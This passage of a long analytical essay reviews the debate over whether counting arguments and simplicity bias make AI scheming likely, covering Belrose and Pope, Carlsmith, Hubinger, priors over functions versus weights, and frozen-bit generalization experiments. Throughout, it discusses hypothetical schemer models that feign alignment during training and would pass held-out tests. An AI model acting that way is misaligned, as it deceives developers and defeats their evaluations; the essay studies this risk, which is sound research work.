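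So the strict inference fails for functions, and Belrose and Pope conclude that it fails for goals too. They blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when nothing is known to favor any of them. They also write a hazy version of the parody, in which overfitting should get substantial weight because there are lots of ways to overfit and still do well in training. They think Carlsmith's hazy argument has the same flaw as the strict one but is vaguer about what is being counted. They end by suggesting a credence of perhaps 0.1% or less that scheming will arise spontaneously in future AI.

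### Bob plays golf

The parody adds little to Carlsmith's own criticism of the strict argument. The hazy version is the one that matters, and he defended it in a published reply. He accepts that the same reasoning would have given substantial weight to overfitting, but thinks this would have been reasonable for someone who had not yet seen how networks behave.

In the reply, Bob lives in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. If all we know is that he ate out on Saturday, he probably ate Chinese food. We then learn that Bob went out for another leisure activity the week before. The city has a thousand movie theaters, a hundred golf courses and one escape room, so the same reasoning suggests he saw a movie, but he played golf. Carlsmith thinks this shouldn't make us much less confident that Bob ate Chinese food, because learning that he likes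 golf tells us little about his taste in food.

The analogy slightly understates the evidence against the hazy argument. Golf and dinner are almost unrelated, while overfitting and scheming both concern what a network does on inputs outside its training set. There is also much more evidence than one round of golf would provide, because networks have generalized well on a huge variety of tasks.

But nearly all of that evidence consists of good scores on new examples, and a capable schemer would score well too. It has learned what the developers want and can do it on inputs it has never seen, for as long as that serves its purposes, so it hasn't overfitted in the ordinary sense. The scores alone therefore aren't evidence that a model is aligned rather than scheming.

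The fact that networks generalize could still count against schemers indirectly, by revealing a general preference of SGD that also disfavors them. Carlsmith says he would find such an argument interesting, but it has to name the preference, which means identifying something that networks that generalize have in common and schemers lack. Behaving similarly in training and afterwards doesn't separate the two, because a schemer also pursues the same goal in both. Computing a simple function might, but people disagree about whether schemers are simple.

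A reader commenting on the essay extended the parody from sums to a real case of goal misgeneralization. An agent had learned to run to the end of the level instead of getting the coin, and researchers corrected this by moving the coin in just a couple of percent of its training levels. Astronomically many strange rules other than "get the coin" would also have fitted those levels, but the agent didn't learn any of them. Another reader replied that the agent was far too simple to scheme. The result is therefore good evidence against naive counting of goals in general, but it doesn't apply to the particular goals Carlsmith counts, which moving the coin would not rule out.

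### How engineers got rid of overfitting

Another objection to the parody is that networks didn't always generalize so well. Engineers worked hard to find methods that prevent overfitting, and someone who trained networks without knowing those methods would have run into it repeatedly. On this view, the fact that people have solved overfitting doesn't show that they were wrong to expect it, and scheming may be a problem we haven't solved yet.

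This is partly right. Caballero and colleagues trained their addition networks with weight decay, a standard remedy for overfitting that shrinks the weights during training. They did not use dropout, another remedy, which switches off random parts of the network. The Oxford tanh network that started with very large weights did overfit, even on simple targets. The parody's conclusion is therefore false for the networks in use partly because engineers avoid those that overfit. But this can't be the whole explanation. Random ReLU networks favor simple functions before any training, over a wide range of starting weights, so engineers did not have to create the bias from nothing.

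The more important difference is that overfitting is easy to detect. People found remedies for it by testing networks on examples held out of training and dropping methods that did badly. If developers tried to get rid of scheming the same way, they would keep whichever methods produced models that pass the tests, and a good enough schemer would pass them. The history of overfitting is therefore less reassuring than it seems, even if SGD turns out to have no particular bias toward schemers.

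### Does 0.1% follow?

Showing that an argument is bad removes a reason to believe its conclusion, but it doesn't make the conclusion improbable unless there was little other reason to believe it. Belrose and Pope say they surveyed the main arguments for scheming and found them all seriously lacking, and they briefly list some features of neural networks that they think make scheming unlikely. A figure as low as 0.1% has to rest on that survey and those features, because the parody can't justify it.

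Carlsmith objects that the survey leaves out two arguments from his report that consider how a model changes during training instead of comparing finished models. In one, a model happens to develop a long-term goal before it understands that it is in training, and once it understands, it starts strategically doing what training rewards. In the other, the model already understands its situation, and giving it a long-term goal is the easiest way for SGD to improve its score. Both arguments are more plausible because many different goals would motivate this behavior, but neither assumes that SGD is equally likely to pick each one.

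Estimates of how likely deceptive alignment is still vary widely. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, says that the path to it "ranges from very unlikely to plausible", depending on how the AI is deployed and on its inductive biases, which are the factors other than the data that influence which solution training finds.

The blog post *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) takes a position between the two sides. In replies to comments, its author accepts that counting gives some evidence, unlike Belrose and Pope, but thinks it should change our minds less the less the counting resembles how developers actually train these systems. As an example, the author considers every possible set of DNA that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse. Hardly any of these organisms would have legs, and most would be little more than blobs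 of brain, yet it turned out not to be very hard for a selection process to produce legs reliably. The author says we don't know how hard it is to set up a process that just as reliably produces AI that doesn't kill us.

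## Should one count functions, weight settings or programs?

Belrose and Pope's count for addition gives an equal chance to every function that fits the training examples. The Oxford researchers had shown years earlier that random networks are more likely to compute some functions than others. Much of the argument that followed Belrose and Pope's essay was about what to count instead.

### How the Oxford results reached AI safety

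Joar Skalse, who had worked on the Oxford papers, wrote a short post about them on the forum LessWrong in 2020, *Why Neural Networks Generalise, and Why They Are (Kind of) Bayesian*. It cites the two papers that measured random networks and a third, *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), which compares random sampling with training. Skalse thought that neural networks might well become part of an artificial general intelligence, and that nobody could predict how such a system would behave in new situations without understanding which functions networks are biased toward. Among other risks, he mentioned mesa-optimization, in which a trained model itself searches for ways to achieve some objective. He didn't say whether the bias toward simple functions made this more or less likely.

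A reader who later reviewed the post reduced the papers to a model that the reader called "kind-of-silly" but basically accurate. A large network has so many weights that the settings with the lowest error form a long ridge instead of a single peak, so we need to know where on the ridge training ends up. In this model, training simply picks a weight setting from the posterior. The chance of getting a network of some kind A is then

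$$P(A\mid S)=\frac{\int \mathbf{1}[\theta\in A\ \text{and}\ f_\theta\ \text{fits}\ S]\;p(\theta)\,d\theta}{\int \mathbf{1}[f_\theta\ \text{fits}\ S]\;p(\theta)\,d\theta}$$

Here A could be the set of all weight settings that make the network a schemer. If the model is right, the chance that training produces a schemer depends on A's probability under the initialization distribution, not on how many different functions schemers could compute.

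Hubinger's 2022 talk links to Skalse's post, and Carlsmith cites the 2020 paper when considering whether training favors simplicity. The results were most central to the dispute in a draft of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who had read the draft, recalled in the comments that it attributed the error in both counting arguments, the one for scheming and the parody about overfitting, to counting functions instead of weight settings. Belrose and Pope dropped this explanation before publication and blamed the principle of indifference instead. Turner thought the change weakened the essay because readers now had to work out for themselves why indifference over functions was a mistake. One of the two authors replied that indifference reasoning was a mistake in general, whatever it was applied to.

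### One network, several counts

The perceptron with a threshold is small enough to compare the counts directly. Its three training examples left only two functions, "always 0" and AND. The odds between them are even if we count functions. They are 13 to 1 in favor of "always 0" if initialization draws the weights and threshold uniformly from a cube, and about 19 to 1 if it draws each of them from the same bell curve centered on zero.

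The counts also differ in larger networks. If we pick a Boolean function uniformly at random, flipping one input bit changes its output half the time on average. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* cites a 2018 result by De Palma and colleagues, who showed that ReLU networks with random weights compute functions that are much less sensitive to such flips.

Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues trained networks to fit the training examples while rewarding them for getting other examples wrong. The resulting "poisoned" networks did no better than chance on new examples. The researchers also plotted the path of an ordinary training run and found similarly bad solutions near it, with test accuracy below 53% on a task where guessing gives 50%. The ordinary run still ended at 98.5%. This would be expected if the bad solutions were numerous but took up very little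 volume in weight space, though SGD might also avoid them for some other reason.

We can also count programs. One reader of the essay imagined a network as a Python file of one megabyte, or 8 million bits. If a table of all the training examples takes up half the file, the other half can contain anything, so there are about 2 to the power 4,000,000 files with such a table. If a short program of one kilobyte, or 8,000 bits, also gets all the training examples right, it leaves 7,992,000 bits free for comments, unused code or gibberish, so about 2 to the power 7,992,000 files contain it.

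The most generous assumption for memorization is that every way of filling the free half of the table file leads to different behavior on new inputs. In that case, 2 to the power 4,000,000 functions memorize the examples, while the short program computes only one function. But the files that contain the short program outnumber the files with the table by a factor of 2 to the power 3,992,000, because every bit that a program doesn't need doubles the number of files that can contain it. So overfitting is overwhelmingly likely if we count functions and overwhelmingly unlikely if we count files.

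Hubinger illustrated this with a puzzle about data points that lie on a straight line. Someone argues that a learner will memorize the points, because there is only one way to implement a line but many ways to memorize the points and do something arbitrary elsewhere. Hubinger answered that there are a huge number of ways to implement a line, for example by taking the simplest program that does it and adding more and more comments. He therefore thought the parody showed only that Belrose and Pope had counted badly, and that a correct count would predict generalization.

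### Chords, cubes and the principle of indifference

In the published essay, Belrose and Pope object to any argument that assigns equal probabilities out of ignorance. Dice land on each side equally often only because people make them that way. A die in the air can have any orientation, and if we assigned every orientation the same probability, we would expect the die to come to rest on a corner fairly often. We could even divide the possibilities into "it happens" and "it doesn't", and give every event a probability of 50%.

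A standard example is Bertrand's paradox, which they mention in a footnote and *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (the blog post of May 2026) works through in full. It concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle (a straight line from one point on the circle to another) is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle.

One way to draw the chord is to pick both endpoints at random. We can turn the triangle so that one corner is at the first endpoint. The corners divide the circle into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than a side only if its other end is on the arc opposite that corner, so the probability is 1/3. Or we can pick the chord's distance from the center at random, anywhere from zero to the full radius. The sides of the triangle are half a radius from the center, and chords closer to the center are longer, so the probability is 1/2.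 We can also pick the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disk. The chord is longer than a side if the midpoint falls within half a radius of the center, a region with a quarter of the disk's area, so the probability is 1/4.

All three calculations are correct. Each applies to a different way of drawing a chord, and the phrase "a random chord" doesn't specify which way to use.

The philosopher Michael Huemer has proposed a restriction that would save the principle of indifference in some cases. If one quantity explains another, he thinks we should apply the principle only to the one that does the explaining. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one meter. If we treat all side lengths as equally likely, the chance that a cube's side is under half a meter is 1/2. If we treat all volumes as equally likely, the chance is 1/8, because a cube with half-meter sides has a volume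 of one eighth of a cubic meter. If the factory's machine cuts each cube to a chosen side length, then length explains volume, and Huemer's rule gives 1/2.

Belrose and Pope don't accept Huemer's view, but they think that many people who worry about scheming implicitly rely on something like it. If an AI contains a goal that explains its behavior, we could be indifferent about goals without being indifferent about behavior, and the parody about overfitting would no longer apply. They therefore argue that such goals don't exist. Belrose later explained that this was a fallback argument against what they saw as the most plausible way to rescue the counting argument, so readers who already reject the principle of indifference don't need it.

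But even if an AI has a goal that explains its behavior, the goal has an explanation too. A random number generator sets the starting weights, training adjusts them, and the final weights determine everything the network does. If we apply Huemer's rule to this chain, we should assign the initial probabilities to the starting weights. We don't need to assume indifference over those weights, because engineers specify their distribution in the code. Bertrand's chord problem is different because it doesn't specify a method for choosing the chord.

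In the comments on the essay, a co-author similarly argued that the correct calculation uses the distribution from which the starting weights are drawn, rather than ordinary volume. The co-author wouldn't call this a counting argument, because it doesn't depend on indifference.

The choice of distribution over the weights can matter a lot. Most of the volume of a large cube with many dimensions is far from its center, so a uniform distribution over the cube would make most weights large. In the Oxford experiments with tanh networks, increasing the spread of the weights from 1 to 8 was enough to make complex functions dominate. Counting weight settings instead of functions, without specifying a distribution over the weights, can therefore lead back to the conclusion that networks overfit.

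*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* compares the choice of what to count to a map projection. Greenland looks almost as large as Africa on a Mercator map, and a kind of mind may similarly look common or rare depending on how we lay out the possibilities. One reader objected that minds that value human happiness would take up a tiny share in almost all of the ways to lay out the possibilities. The author replied that this objection counts layouts, so it is itself a counting argument with the same weakness.

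The reader then suggested the space of all possible weight settings for an enormous transformer, with each weight stored in a fixed number format. Some of these settings would give a superintelligence, and the reader expected only a vanishingly small fraction of those to be friendly. The author thought this was a more reasonable place to start, but said that other starting points would give much less pessimistic answers.

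The proposal is more specific than a count of goals, but it treats every stored number as equally likely, which nobody would do when building a network. In the usual 32-bit format, about half of the positive numbers are below 1 and the rest go up to about 3 × 10³⁸, so many of the weights would have absurd sizes. The friendly fraction might also be tiny with a realistic distribution, but the reader gives no calculation. The reader also accepts that almost all the work lies in finding out how the details of training change the initial odds.

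Another reader thought the post proved too much, because its argument would apply to all probabilistic reasoning about new situations. The author answered that probability theory has rules for updating initial probabilities but not for choosing them. A third reader pointed out that people who start with different assumptions about Bertrand's chord will agree once they have enough evidence. This is why choosing the wrong prior is often harmless, but the evidence has to distinguish between the possibilities. If a schemer and an aligned model would give the same answers to all the training examples, those examples don't change the prior odds between them.

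In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges applies the criticism to an older claim about programs. In a 2008 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky considered all minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or less. He noted that a claim about all of these minds has two to the trillionth power chances to be false, while a claim that at least one of them has some property has as many chances to be true. Gyges accepts that a large space can show that a dangerous mind is possible, but says it doesn't show that one is likely unless we draw minds from the space at random. He compares the stronger claim to the creationist argument that evolution could never find a working protein because most sequences of amino acids do nothing. The proteins for seeing red and green are about 96% similar, so evolution could get from one to the other without searching all possible proteins.

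This is a good reply to anyone who treats all trillion-bit programs as equally likely minds. It is weaker against Hubinger, who weights programs by length.

### How many saints are there?

Hubinger said in the comments that the essay didn't rebut his argument. He agreed that counting functions doesn't work, but said the counting arguments he liked had always been about "parameterizations", the different ways to implement a function. He illustrated this with programs written by coin toss, as in Levin's theorem, where a program that is ten bits shorter is 1,024 times as likely. Belrose objected that a prior that favors short programs so strongly isn't indifferent. Hubinger replied that it follows from being indifferent about each bit. Belrose was talking about indifference between programs, which a prior can't have if it is indifferent about each bit.

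Turner asked how Hubinger's argument could have been about parameterizations (weight settings) when Hubinger had said there was "only one saint", meaning the model the talk called Christ, which has exactly the values its developers want. Any function a network can compute has infinitely many weight settings. For example, in a ReLU network we can double all the weights and the threshold going into a hidden unit and halve the weights coming out of it without changing the function. Swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, also leaves the function unchanged, so a layer of 40 units can be rearranged in about 8 × 10⁴⁷ ways.

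Hubinger answered that he had been giving a high-level explanation in a talk. He also said there need not be infinitely many saints, because he usually prefers priors that limit total computation, which leaves finitely many programs.

The transcript supports both to some extent. An audience member asked whether "model space" meant the network's behavior or its weights. Hubinger said that the mapping between the two wasn't quite one-to-one, since several weight settings can implement the same function, but that it was "pretty close". He usually meant either the weights or the function over all possible inputs. He was therefore aware of the distinction in 2022 but didn't think it mattered much. The results of the Oxford experiments depended almost entirely on it, because some functions on seven bits had vastly more weight settings than others.

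Turner's objection shows that the number one can't be a count of weight settings, but it doesn't establish whether a correct count would favor saints or schemers. There are infinitely many weight settings for schemers too. Each wedge in the two-weight perceptron also contains infinitely many points, yet some wedges are twice as likely as others. Counting rearrangements of the units favors neither saints nor schemers, because it multiplies the volume for every function by the same factor. To compare the two, we would need to know their shares of the initialization distribution.

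Hubinger said he would gladly run a counting argument over the actual weight space, but he didn't think anyone understood that space well enough to do so effectively. Turner said this was basically his own position. But Turner concluded that counting arguments provide practically no evidence of scheming until someone can say how much of weight space leads to it. In the meantime, Hubinger uses the most realistic substitutes he can reason about, such as a circuit prior, which favors small logical circuits, or a speed prior, which favors programs that need little computation.

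Belrose thought these substitutes were irrelevant. Training a neural network adjusts the numbers in a calculation whose structure, size and running time are fixed in advance, rather than searching through programs of different lengths. Belrose suggested looking instead at the neural network Gaussian process, the function prior of a random network with extremely wide layers. Mathematicians can describe this prior exactly, without sampling billions of networks.

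Hubinger replied that he liked this sort of counting argument, but that it is very hard to connect such low-level properties to something like deception. The critics answered that they had never seen anyone make the argument. Hubinger acknowledged having no airtight mathematical case that deception was likely, and said he now expected to learn more from experiments than from theory.

The two sides agreed more than the tone of their exchange suggests. Both accepted that a random network's prior is a better guide than a count of functions, and neither had used it to estimate how likely scheming is. I think Turner is right that the burden of proof is on whoever wants to use the count as evidence. A substitute prior can show that a counting argument is coherent, but not that it is true of neural networks. The same standard applies to anyone who says that a random network's prior makes scheming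 unlikely.

### Multiplying the number by the probability

Another exchange under the essay comes closer to a usable method. One reader pointed out that counting works for a lottery because every ticket has the same chance of winning. But suppose a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips. Almost every possible guess about the coin's bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that its chance of landing heads is close to 0.6. The reader asked why we should count the possibilities at all if we are going to weight them by simplicity anyway. Another reader replied that we just multiply the number of possibilities by their relative probability.

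To see what this does to the counting argument, suppose that one model fits the training data and that N variants of some other kind fit it too. Each variant is k bits more complex than the single rival. If every extra bit of complexity halves a model's prior probability, the odds in favor of getting one of the variants are

$$\frac{P(\text{any variant})}{P(\text{rival})}=N\cdot 2^{-k}$$

Suppose there are N = 2⁴⁰ variants, or about a trillion, and one rival. The odds are 2¹⁰ to 1, or 1,024 to 1, in favor of the variants if k is 30, and 1,024 to 1 against them if k is 50.

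The odds also depend on the strength of the bias. The tanh network with large starting weights behaved roughly as if each extra bit divided a function's probability by 1.6 instead of 2. The last column of the table uses this weaker bias, which makes the odds N · 2^(−2k/3).

| Extra bits k for each variant | Odds if each bit halves the probability | Odds if each bit divides it by about 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
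| 30 | 1,024 to 1 for the variants | about 1,000,000 to 1 for |
| 40 | even | about 10,000 to 1 for |
| 50 | 1,024 to 1 against | about 100 to 1 for |

Both networks have a simplicity bias, but with k at 50, the stronger bias makes the rival almost certain and the weaker one makes it very unlikely.

Counting and simplicity are therefore parts of one calculation. Steven Byrnes, another commenter on the essay, makes a similar point by comparing complete statements such as "the goal is aardvark" and "the goal is abacus" with the incomplete statement "the goal is", which is shorter than any of them. A program that stopped there might take its goal from whatever random bits came next in memory. If it takes 40 bits to name a goal, there are 2⁴⁰ possible goals, and each complete statement is 40 bits longer than the incomplete one. The formula gives 2⁴⁰ × 2⁻⁴⁰ = 1, so the complete statements together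 have the same weight as the incomplete one. Treating the number of possible goals and the simplicity of leaving the goal open as separate evidence for scheming would be double counting.

Byrnes also points out that if the question is what a powerful AI will be like, the comparison should include only models capable of long-term planning and effective deception. A random network almost certainly can't do either. Schemers are therefore extremely rare before training, but equally capable aligned models are rare too, and the ratio between them could be anything. He accepts that counting provides negligible evidence if there are other reasons to think that an AI won't be in a position to scheme.

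For real networks, it's difficult to find any of the numbers in the formula. N depends on which differences between models we count. We also can't get k by compressing a description of each model, because functions with the same Lempel-Ziv score can have very different probabilities. What the formula needs is the number of times the probability halves between the rival and a variant in the network's own prior:

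$$k=\log_2\frac{P(\text{rival})}{P(\text{variant})}$$

If the variants have different probabilities, we have to add up those probabilities one by one. Belrose made a similar point in the comments, writing that "lots of ways" to get some kind of network should mean that such networks have a high measure, which is an empirical claim. The function prior replaces the count with a weighted sum, and we can't tell which side the sum favors without measuring the weights. The Oxford researchers measured them for Boolean functions, but nobody has done so for schemers and aligned models. In the example with a trillion variants, a 20-bit error in k could turn odds of a thousand to one for scheming into a thousand to one against.

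## Can a finding about functions be a finding about goals?

A counting argument compares models by their goals, but P(f) is the probability of a function. Take two chess programs that both play to win, one at a beginner's level and one at a grandmaster's. They have the same goal but choose different moves in many positions, so they compute different functions. What a program does depends on its skill and its information as well as its goal. A goal G therefore corresponds at best to a large class of functions, and its probability after training is a sum over that class:

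$$P(G\mid S)=\sum_{f\in G}P(f\mid S)$$

A simplicity bias makes some terms of this sum larger and others smaller. To know its effect on the total, we would need to know which functions belong to the class, and we can't determine that from behaviour alone.

### One function, many goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation and wants to work out the person's goals. They split behaviour into a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those scores into actions. A pair (p, R) explains the behaviour if applying p to R produces it.

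Some very odd pairs always pass this test. In one, the person gets a reward of 1 for whatever they actually do, and always picks the highest reward. In another, they get −1 for whatever they do and 0 for everything else, and always pick the lowest reward. In a third, they have no preferences and simply act that way.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the odd pairs of planner and reward function, because they are among the simplest available. Each takes only a few instructions to build from the behaviour itself, and no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour, since running the planner on the reward function reproduces it. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that any sensible pair has a counterpart of similar complexity, with the opposite reward function and a planner that always acts against that reward function. They conclude that the observer has to make assumptions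 about what people want or how they reason.

So even if training reliably found the simplest function that fits the training data, that wouldn't tell us which goal to attribute to the model. But the proof covers only evidence from behaviour, and researchers can also look inside a network.

### One function, several mechanisms

Looking inside networks trained on the same task doesn't always reveal a single method either. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks to add numbers from 0 to 58 and wrap around at 59, as a clock wraps around at 12. The networks they focused on represented the numbers as points on a circle. Some then added the two numbers' angles, which is how people read a clock. Others found the midpoint between the two points and worked out which "pizza slice" of the circle it was in. Small changes to a network's design or starting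 weights could change which method it used.

The two methods give the same answers but different output scores. If two numbers are almost opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre, where the slices are hard to tell apart, so a pizza network's scores favour the right answer by a smaller margin. For one network, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the output scores, and the clock formula for about 75%. P(f) counts the weight settings for both methods together if f records only the final answer.

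McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the clock and pizza methods are two versions of one algorithm. In both, each unit responds to a group of candidate answers that includes the right one, and combining enough groups identifies the right one. Whether two networks work the same way internally therefore depends on how detailed the description is.

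Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found a similar problem in a network that computes XOR with two hidden layers of three units each. They tested two candidate algorithms by changing the network's internal values and checking whether its output changed as each algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, each in several places in the network. If the standard tests can't single out one explanation of how a network computes XOR, we should be careful about claims to have found the goal of a much larger model.

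Belrose and Pope argue in a footnote that an agent's goal can't change without changing its behaviour in some possible situation, and that a change which never affected behaviour would have no practical consequences. I think this is mostly right, although two networks that currently behave identically could respond differently to further training. If we knew a model's whole function, we would hardly need to ask about its goals. But developers see how a model behaves in only some situations, and for safety they want to know what it will do in the others.

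### Goal slots and habits

Some people who worry about scheming picture a goal as a separate part of the model. Carlsmith describes this as a "goal slot" attached to a "goal-achieving engine". Changing the slot from "get coins" to "get cupcakes" would make the engine immediately pursue cupcakes with the same skill. Belrose and Pope use the term "goal realism" for the view that goals are fundamental causes of behaviour. They prefer "goal reductionism", the view that a model learns many habits, triggered by different situations, and that people may describe the overall pattern as a goal.

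They give two main engineering reasons. The first is that a general engine is inefficient, because it has to keep information that might help with some other goal and can't take shortcuts that work only for the current one. The second is that training a whole network for one task usually works better than assembling it from reusable parts.

The other reason is that a model might contain something that looks like a goal without pursuing it in any general way. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model suggests many plans for an operation, a second network scores each plan by how likely it is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest score. If the system considers vastly more plans, they expect it to find ones that exploit quirks of the scoring network, such as having staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. They don't expect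 it to start blackmailing administrators into cancelling surgery.

This is a good argument against assuming that every internal score is an ambition. But in the example, the scorer is trained only on past medical plans, and the system doesn't understand how its plans would affect the scorer or the hospital. The example therefore shows only that internal search needn't lead to scheming, not that it won't. The cost argument has a similar limit, because a model that must handle many tasks may benefit from a general planner even if a narrow model wouldn't. As one reader of the essay pointed out, people don't have a neat goal slot either, yet some change to a person's brain could presumably make them consistently pursue something else.

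Another reader defended goals as a way to make predictions. We could describe a chess program with a giant table that lists when it advances a pawn, castles or takes a knight. Or we could say that it is trying to win, which is much shorter and helps us predict its moves in positions that aren't in the table. A reductionist can accept this, because a summary of behaviour can be useful without naming a separate part of the machine.

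It also suggests how goals might connect to simplicity. If a short planner and a short goal together generate a function, that function has a short description:

$$K(f)\lesssim K(\text{planner})+K(\text{goal})+c$$

A function that results from long calculations toward a simple goal may have outputs that look patternless to a compression program, as the digits of π do. Its Lempel-Ziv score could then be very high, so the Boolean experiments give little reason to expect that a random network would favour it.

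### What is the frog snapping at?

Belrose and Pope also take an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Frogs evolved to snap at flies, and the small black dots in the air around a pond are usually flies. In *Against Darwinism*, Fodor points out that selecting a mechanism for catching flies is not the same as selecting it for catching "ambient black nuisances", even if the two always coincide. He thought this was a serious problem for the theory of natural selection, since snapping at either would have fed the frog equally well.

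*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* follows the philosopher Alex Rosenberg in rejecting the question. It argues that a frog has no precise internal goal for evolution to get right or wrong. Evolution only had to produce a frog that behaves well in the situations it is likely to meet. SGD likewise only has to produce a model that behaves well in the situations it is likely to meet, which is easier than giving it a precise goal. Belrose and Pope say that a model that behaves well in all those situations is aimed at the right things in every sense that matters.

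However, Rafael Ventura reads Fodor's argument as a puzzle about situations that haven't occurred, in which the black dots a frog sees aren't flies. Whether the frog would snap at a black bead flicked past it is a fact about its behaviour, even if there is no fact about what it "really" wants. Reductionism removes the puzzle about inner goals but doesn't explain how the frog responds to beads.

The same is true of an AI system in a situation that training didn't cover. Readers objected that selection acts on the situations that occur in training, which may differ from those the system meets later. One cited birth rates of 0.78 children per woman in South Korea and 1.0 in China, which are lower than natural selection would favour. Belrose and Pope themselves say it is an open question which learned patterns become more influential in unfamiliar situations. That is the main question for anyone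 worried about scheming, and it arises even if the system has no goal slot.

### A bit that is always 0 in training

A hypothetical example, which nobody has run as an experiment, shows how little simplicity alone may settle. Suppose a network takes seven input bits, and the last bit is always 0 in training and always 1 in deployment. Training covers all 64 inputs that end in 0, and the network gets every one right. The developers want it to apply the same rule in deployment.

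Again 2⁶⁴ functions fit, and almost all of them have no pattern on the 64 inputs ending in 1. If each extra bit of complexity only halves a function's probability, the combined probability of these patternless functions is still significant, but a somewhat stronger bias toward simplicity would rule out nearly all of them.

That still leaves several short rules. The network could ignore the last bit, as the developers intended, or it could output a constant or invert its answer when that bit is 1.

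Suppose the right answer is a copy of the first bit, a, and call the last bit b. The table gives each rule's Lempel-Ziv score on seven-bit inputs, calculated as in the Oxford experiments. The final column gives each rule's prior probability in the two-input perceptron with a threshold, using the uniform starting weights from earlier.

| Rule | Output when b = 1 | Formula | Lempel-Ziv score | P(f) in the perceptron |
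|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the last bit | a | a | 21 | 2/48 |
| Switch to 0 | 0 | a and not b | 24.5 | 2/48 |
| Switch to 1 | 1 | a or b | 24.5 | 2/48 |
| Invert | not a | a XOR b | 28 | 0 |

All four scores are close together on a scale where random strings reach 179. The perceptron can't compute XOR, so it can't invert its answer, but it gives the other three rules equal probability. After training on b = 0, it therefore has a 1 in 3 chance of following the intended rule.

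Good results on ordinary test inputs wouldn't remove this problem. Mingard and colleagues tested their networks on inputs scattered among the training examples. Describing a rule that is wrong on one scattered input takes about 7 extra bits to identify the exception among the 128 inputs. If each extra bit halves the probability, all 64 rules with one error are together only half as likely as the correct rule. But when a single input bit marks the whole unseen half, a few extra bits of description are enough to change all 64 answers at once.

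### Networks with a frozen input

Experiments on trained networks are more encouraging than the table. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks*, froze one input bit during training and let it vary afterwards. In one task, three bits of the input selected a group of other bits, and the right answer was the majority value in that group. They froze each of the other eight bits in turn and trained each kind of network 40 times. Ordinary layered networks and transformers mostly learned to ignore the frozen bit. A third design, MLP-Mixer, did so less consistently.

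Their proposed explanation is a preference for a different kind of simplicity, low degree. If each bit is written as 1 or −1, a function can be written as a sum of products of its inputs. Its degree is the largest number of inputs multiplied together in any of those products. If the frozen bit b is always 1 in training, a rule g that ignores b gives the same answers as the product b × g. But b × g inverts the answer when b becomes −1, and its degree is one higher. The rules that switch to a constant when b changes also contain this product. A preference for low degree therefore selects the rule that ignores the bit, even though the rules have almost the same length.

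Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, proved that some simplified networks have this preference and found it in transformers with 15 input bits. It was weaker in some other designs and with very large training steps. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* gives a related bias as a reason to doubt that models will suddenly turn on people. That bias is toward "low frequency" functions, whose outputs change little as their inputs change. For Boolean functions, degree plays a role similar to frequency, as *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (2024) notes, so the frozen-bit experiments give that argument some support.

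This preference can lead to a function the developers don't want, though. Suppose a network has to learn the majority vote of three people, but the first two never both vote no in training. The lowest-degree function that fits the training data outputs yes when those two vote no and the third votes yes, even though the majority voted no. Ignoring a frozen bit is also a mistake if the right answer depends on it. Abbe and colleagues give an example in which the true function may be easier to describe than the low-degree one that networks tend to learn. The claim that networks prefer simple functions can therefore lead to opposite predictions, depending on how simplicity is measured.

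### What the frozen bit leaves out

The invented example captures one part of the worry about scheming. Perfect training scores don't determine how a network behaves after deployment, and a short rule can respond to a cue that distinguishes training from deployment. But a network that inverts its answers isn't a schemer. It has no plan, no model of the world, and no knowledge that anyone is training it. It does well on inputs ending in 0 because its rule happens to be right there, not because good scores serve some further purpose for it.

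This also makes the toy problem much easier to fix. The developers could add two training examples that end in 1 and have different right answers. Neither constant would fit both examples, and inversion would get both wrong. But a schemer would treat similar examples as more training and answer them correctly.

To extend the example to a schemer, we would have to replace the three rules with three goals and add a planner that can work out when behaving well would serve its goal. The simplicity of the resulting function would depend on how the network represents those goals and how much extra reasoning each requires, neither of which we can read off a truth table.

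## Would a bias toward simplicity favour aligned models or schemers?

Hubinger's simplicity argument for expecting schemers uses a model whose planner can work toward any goal. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, he divides such a model into a world model (its knowledge of how things work), an optimization procedure (its method of finding plans) and a goal. He treats the complexity of the whole as roughly the sum of the parts:

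$$K(\text{model})\approx K(\text{world model})+K(\text{optimization procedure})+K(\text{goal})$$

Any model that does well on hard and varied tasks has to know a lot and plan well. Hubinger therefore assumes that the first two terms are about the same for every kind of model, which leaves only the goals to compare.

The model Hubinger calls Christ has to contain a full description of what the developers want. The one he calls Luther needs a description of where to find that out. Pascal, the schemer, can have any long-term goal, such as making paperclips, so training can give it the simplest one there is. If developers ask for something more complicated, the first two descriptions get longer, but the schemer's does not. He concludes that for a complicated enough task, the schemer has the simplest goal.

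Carlsmith points out that the task may be simple. Developers might reward a model for getting gold coins, which is much easier to describe than human values. Hubinger himself has suggested elsewhere that "minimize the error in predicting the next word" is about as simple as the simplest long-term goals, which is part of why he worries less about models that only learn to predict text.

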